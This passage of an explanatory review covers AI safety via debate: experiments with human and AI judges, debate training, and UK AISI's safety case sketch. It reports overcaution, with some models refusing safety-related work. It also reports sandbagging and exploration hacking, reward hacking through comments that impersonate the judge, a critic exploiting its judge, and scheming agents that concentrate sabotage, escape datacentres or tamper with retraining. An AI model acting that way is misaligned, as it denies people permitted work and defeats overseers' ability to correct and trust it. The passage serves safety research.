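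In the standard debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy wasn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. 53 of its 92 people answered correctly, and 92 coin tosses would give 53 or more heads about one time in eleven. Debate moved misinformed people towards the truth, but it didn't make them reliable judges. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%.

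AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that many of the models already knew the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate. These failures matter because AI judges would have to decide most training debates.

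### Is the truth more persuasive?

The ratings measured by Khan and colleagues support the 2018 proposal's assumption that truth has an advantage in debate, at least for stories with verified quotations. Without an opposing debater, truth seems to lose most of that advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts with an AI adviser instructed to defend a particular answer. When participants got no feedback on their answers, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. The researchers concluded that the two were about equally persuasive. True claims had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their own answer.

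These results count against relying on a single adviser but not against debate, because nobody tried to refute the lie. The truth advantage depends on someone trying to do so.

### Training the debaters

Training could teach debaters to find flaws or to manipulate the judge. A 2023 attempt at the AI company Anthropic produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first improvement, again with judges who could not read the stories. Better verdicts are a means of improving the trained model's own answers, which matters most.

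In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Llama model as the judge. One copy of the Qwen model proposed a solution and another criticised it. The proposer became more accurate than it did under consultancy, but less accurate than when training used the correct answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy probably kept rising because the judge was still more likely to accept better solutions, even when it rejected most solutions. The published comparison uses a single random seed, and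 the team spent more effort on the debate instructions than on the consultancy ones.

The best evidence so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the ratings. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played two roles and learned from both. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it criticised that solution. The judge then voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

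| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers. That is a gain of only two points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

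The researchers consider what happened after the peak more important. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This makes training with Bob more useful, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

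Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and Bob won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob bluffed and invented quotations even within the limit. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. Rebuttals can therefore matter in training, although they did not improve the verdicts that Elasky and colleagues measured.

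In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level, perhaps because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. But training also taught Bob to attack correct solutions, even though he was instructed to confirm them. The test is weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive, because a model may give up an instruction more easily than a goal it learned in training.

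It remains unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques had no further measurable effect. The main test had only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small effect. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the two players must learn together. The results may differ because training can teach a model a trick that works on every question, which selecting among answers to one question can't do. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more readily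 than skill at mathematics did.

Both training experiments of 2026 used mathematics problems with known answers, which let the researchers measure accuracy. But developers would mainly need debate for questions without known answers, where Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report that, as of October 2026, no leading AI company had been documented using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production.

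## Could debate training support a case that an AI is safe?

Even if debate training makes a system more accurate, a developer who wants to use it still has to explain why it is safe. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the practice has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

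In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It describes what a developer would have to show to make such an argument for a system trained by debate. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and the researchers aimed to find out what is missing.

Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, was one of the authors. In a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he said he had worked at Google Brain, then OpenAI, then DeepMind. He regretted that research on debates between people had stalled after the early experiments at OpenAI, and that he had failed to get it started at DeepMind. He said that at AISI "we're trying to do it again".

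### Why AISI began with honesty

Honesty is probably necessary for the safety of very capable systems, because a deceptive system could hide whatever its overseers most need to know. This is the main argument for honesty in UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*. An honest system could also help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it. In a longer post, UK AISI's alignment team added that people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, and that honesty is easier to define and check than most other goals. The team doesn't consider honesty sufficient, since an honest AI researcher can still be wrong.

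Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, whereas in ordinary use it means saying what one believes. This difference matters later in the argument.

The team looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have some property if its training converges (settles on a stable result). Experiments then have to show that real training did converge. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau presents this as a middle way between testing, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving how a model will behave on every input, which seems too hard.

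### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

The sketch is about an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send it a question that would take a person roughly one to three weeks to answer, such as how best to store context in a piece of software. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, then the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model answers developers' questions but can't run code, and it needs a separate safety argument.

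The agent could sabotage the research by faking data, running misleading experiments or hiding bugs in code. To argue that it won't do so successfully, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below ε, a slightly higher limit.
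4. In this setting, a system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

### Has training found the best strategies?

To support the first claim, the developer should have a proof that good debaters can exist with realistic computing power, and training records showing that more training brings little improvement. The developer must then show that training hasn't stopped at a local equilibrium, where small changes of strategy no longer help but a very different one would.

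The proof for prover-estimator debate was unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch. It has since been published, but it needs demanding assumptions. The training record may be harder to interpret. A commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch expected debaters to keep improving at winning as training continued, which would leave developers with no clear sign that they had trained enough. On local equilibria, Buhl and colleagues offer only what they call weak evidence, which is that algorithms can efficiently find equilibria in games whose strategies all fit in a table. Debate is not such a game, because nobody can list every possible argument.

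Current debaters are probably far from equilibrium. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, honesty still won when the researchers turned off the check on quotations. Irving pointed out in the Cognitive Revolution interview that this can't be equilibrium play, because without the check a skilled liar could invent quotations. The models must have been bad at lying or reluctant to lie. The choice of protocol may help, since *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that training is more stable when honesty is the best strategy against any opponent, as it is in the paper's protocol.

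The system itself could also keep training from reaching equilibrium. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, so a model can avoid being changed by never trying certain behaviour that would score highly. This tactic is called exploration hacking. In a debate, Bob might avoid making a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that models can be taught to resist reinforcement learning by holding back. They trained models to underperform on selected biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to restore the ability with reinforcement learning. The models resisted while still doing well on related tasks. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions revealed the tactic, as did adding random noise to their internal parameters. Training on examples of good work quickly restored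 the ability, but developers want debate for tasks where nobody can supply such examples. Leading models without this special training sometimes reasoned about holding back when they knew enough about how they were being trained, but the study found none that successfully resisted training without being taught to.

Buhl and colleagues want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob against her and watch her reward. If it barely falls, she was probably already playing about as well as she could. Such a guarantee would also help against collusion, because a debater that hides its opponent's mistake gives up a win. But nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap.

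A critic on the forum argued that Buhl and colleagues had moved most of the alignment problem into this one requirement. Suppose an AI knows a password that people could check but that no amount of trial and error would find. A full guarantee would have to make the AI reveal it, and a method that could make an AI reveal anything people can verify would come close to solving alignment. Buhl and colleagues are more optimistic because lost reward is easier to define than scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. They also need less than a full guarantee, since withholding one secret barely lowers the average reward, although that secret might be the one that matters.

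### Would the best strategies give correct answers?

Nobody can check all the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the answers of an imaginary process, *M*. It writes out every possible argument and counterargument, follows each one to its end, and has a simulated human judge decide every final point. Running *M* would take far too much computation, and debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following a single path through the arguments.

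The second claim has two parts. The first is that debaters near equilibrium give the same answers as *M*, apart from small disturbances. Obfuscated arguments are the main danger to this part, and the proposed remedy, prover-estimator debate, helps only when the argument is stable.

The second part is that *M* is right about most questions, even when slightly disturbed. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may sense that an experiment will fail without being able to prove it. Accepting falsehoods would be worse. An argument could show that a program is "reliable" on familiar tasks and later assume that it is "reliable" on new ones. If each judge sees only one final point, nobody notices that the word has changed meaning. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future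 protocol will combine the two.

The judges are another weak point because their shared biases won't average out over training, as random mistakes should. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring those biases in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, though the results may not carry over to other subjects. In experiments so far, debate has helped some judges and not others. The model that imitates human judges might also misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest requirements to meet.

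In a follow-up post, one of several collected by Hilton (2025) in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, Irving addresses judges who err systematically. He proposes assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions, and having the protocol report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could reverse the answer. One commenter worried about unfamiliar questions, which people may need a long time to think through. A member of the team replied that the limits of Newtonian physics became visible before anyone had a better theory. Similarly, if people can recognise where their judgement stops being reliable, the system can decline to answer beyond that point. The commenter doubted that anyone can draw such a line in philosophy.

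### Living with the errors that remain

A system that was accurate in training may meet new kinds of tasks in use. To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues therefore propose putting every answer and action through debate and regularly retraining the model on the results. For this to work, the developer has to retrain often enough and update every copy. This claim has the same gaps as the first two, because retraining can only correct errors that the debates expose.

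The safety case also requires a low-stakes setting, Christiano's term for one in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let *D* be the most harm that one decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. Stakes are low if *D* × *k* is small compared with everything that could be lost. With a perfect reward signal, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows at most in proportion to *Dk*√*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If debate leaves an error rate of ε′, there may be a further loss proportional to *D*ε′*T*, which adds a constant amount to the average. Retraining can't prevent a catastrophe caused by a single decision, because it happens only afterwards.

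The fourth claim is that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The agent could do harm by sending out a false paper or malicious code, or by escaping from the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues analyse only the false paper. A separately trained checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent would need to take some minimum number of bad actions to get a false paper through, and that it is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

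In an example that is not from the sketch, suppose that a run has 500 actions and sabotage requires 20 bad ones. If 1% of actions are bad and the errors are independent, the average run has 5 bad actions, and about one run in 3.6 million reaches 20. At 95% accuracy, which the prover-estimator theorem guarantees only under very demanding conditions, the average rises to 25, about 87% of runs reach 20, and the fourth claim fails.

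A scheming system's errors would not be independent. It could behave perfectly in three runs and save 20 bad actions for the fourth. Its error rate would average 1%, but it would succeed in a quarter of its runs. Without independence, an average of 5 bad actions per run guarantees only that at most a quarter of runs have 20 or more. Bad actions could also accumulate across runs, so the developers reset the datacentre. Even then, copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do.

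Buhl and colleagues allow for part of this by assuming every error does as much harm as possible. But they still need a limit on how many errors occur in the same run, and an average error rate doesn't provide one. When critics on the forum said the AI would find a way out, one co-author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might persuade staff to relax the rules, or tamper with the retraining inside the datacentre.

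### Right answers for the wrong reasons

UK AISI's alignment team acknowledges that debate currently aims at correctness rather than honesty. These differ because an honest system can be mistaken, and a system with bad intentions can give correct answers for as long as doing so earns reward.

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards pleasing whoever scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about OpenAI's leaders and the grader, the automated process that scores answers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task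 that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended much more on its predictions of what would score well. The experiment didn't involve debate, and companies normally add safety training before they release a model. Still, debate training also rewards a model for satisfying a judge, so it could have the same effect.

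A defender of the sketch could reply that a reward-seeking system will keep answering correctly as long as debate rewards correct answers, and under the third claim the grading never stops. This argument holds only while the grader is accurate and still has power over the system. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may prefer answers that look correct over ones that are, and in the extreme case might try to take control of the reward process.

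True statements can also mislead, so Holland and colleagues argue that overseers should examine everything a debate conveys as well as its verdict. Pfau describes an assistant that gives only reasonable-looking answers but steers researchers away from a promising idea, or leaves weaknesses in their code to exploit later. AISI's researchers hope to prevent this by making a model choose more or less at random among equally good solutions, so that it can't use the choice for its own ends.

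Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues have a different objection, which is that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced hazards at every stage of its design, and passing tests is only part of the evidence. They argue that a safety case should cover a system from the start of development until its retirement, but those for advanced AI mostly justify the decision to deploy it. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most such cases, because its argument centres on training. They also ask for a systematic analysis of hazards, their likelihood and their severity. The sketch provides little of this, since it names three threats and works through only one.

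### AISI's verdict and later work

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous systems, but hope that earlier systems, under careful restrictions, could do the alignment research needed for later ones. They also suggest having a model propose many possible actions and debating them before it takes one, which might extend the method to higher stakes.

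UK AISI (2026) announced 60 grants for alignment research in February through its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. AISI has also tested directly for the threat in the sketch. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in safety-related work. Buhl and colleagues had proposed combining their argument with behavioural tests of this kind, but a model that aims to please its grader could also pass these tests.

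In the March 2026 interview, before the corrected proof for prover-estimator debate appeared, Irving said that obfuscated arguments were still an unsolved problem and that AI developers had done hardly any work on them. He noted that debates in current experiments last only a couple of rounds, so researchers shouldn't expect them to have all the properties of the full schemes. He thought developers would probably have to combine debate with a way of examining a model's internal workings to reach high confidence, and researchers don't yet know how to do this.
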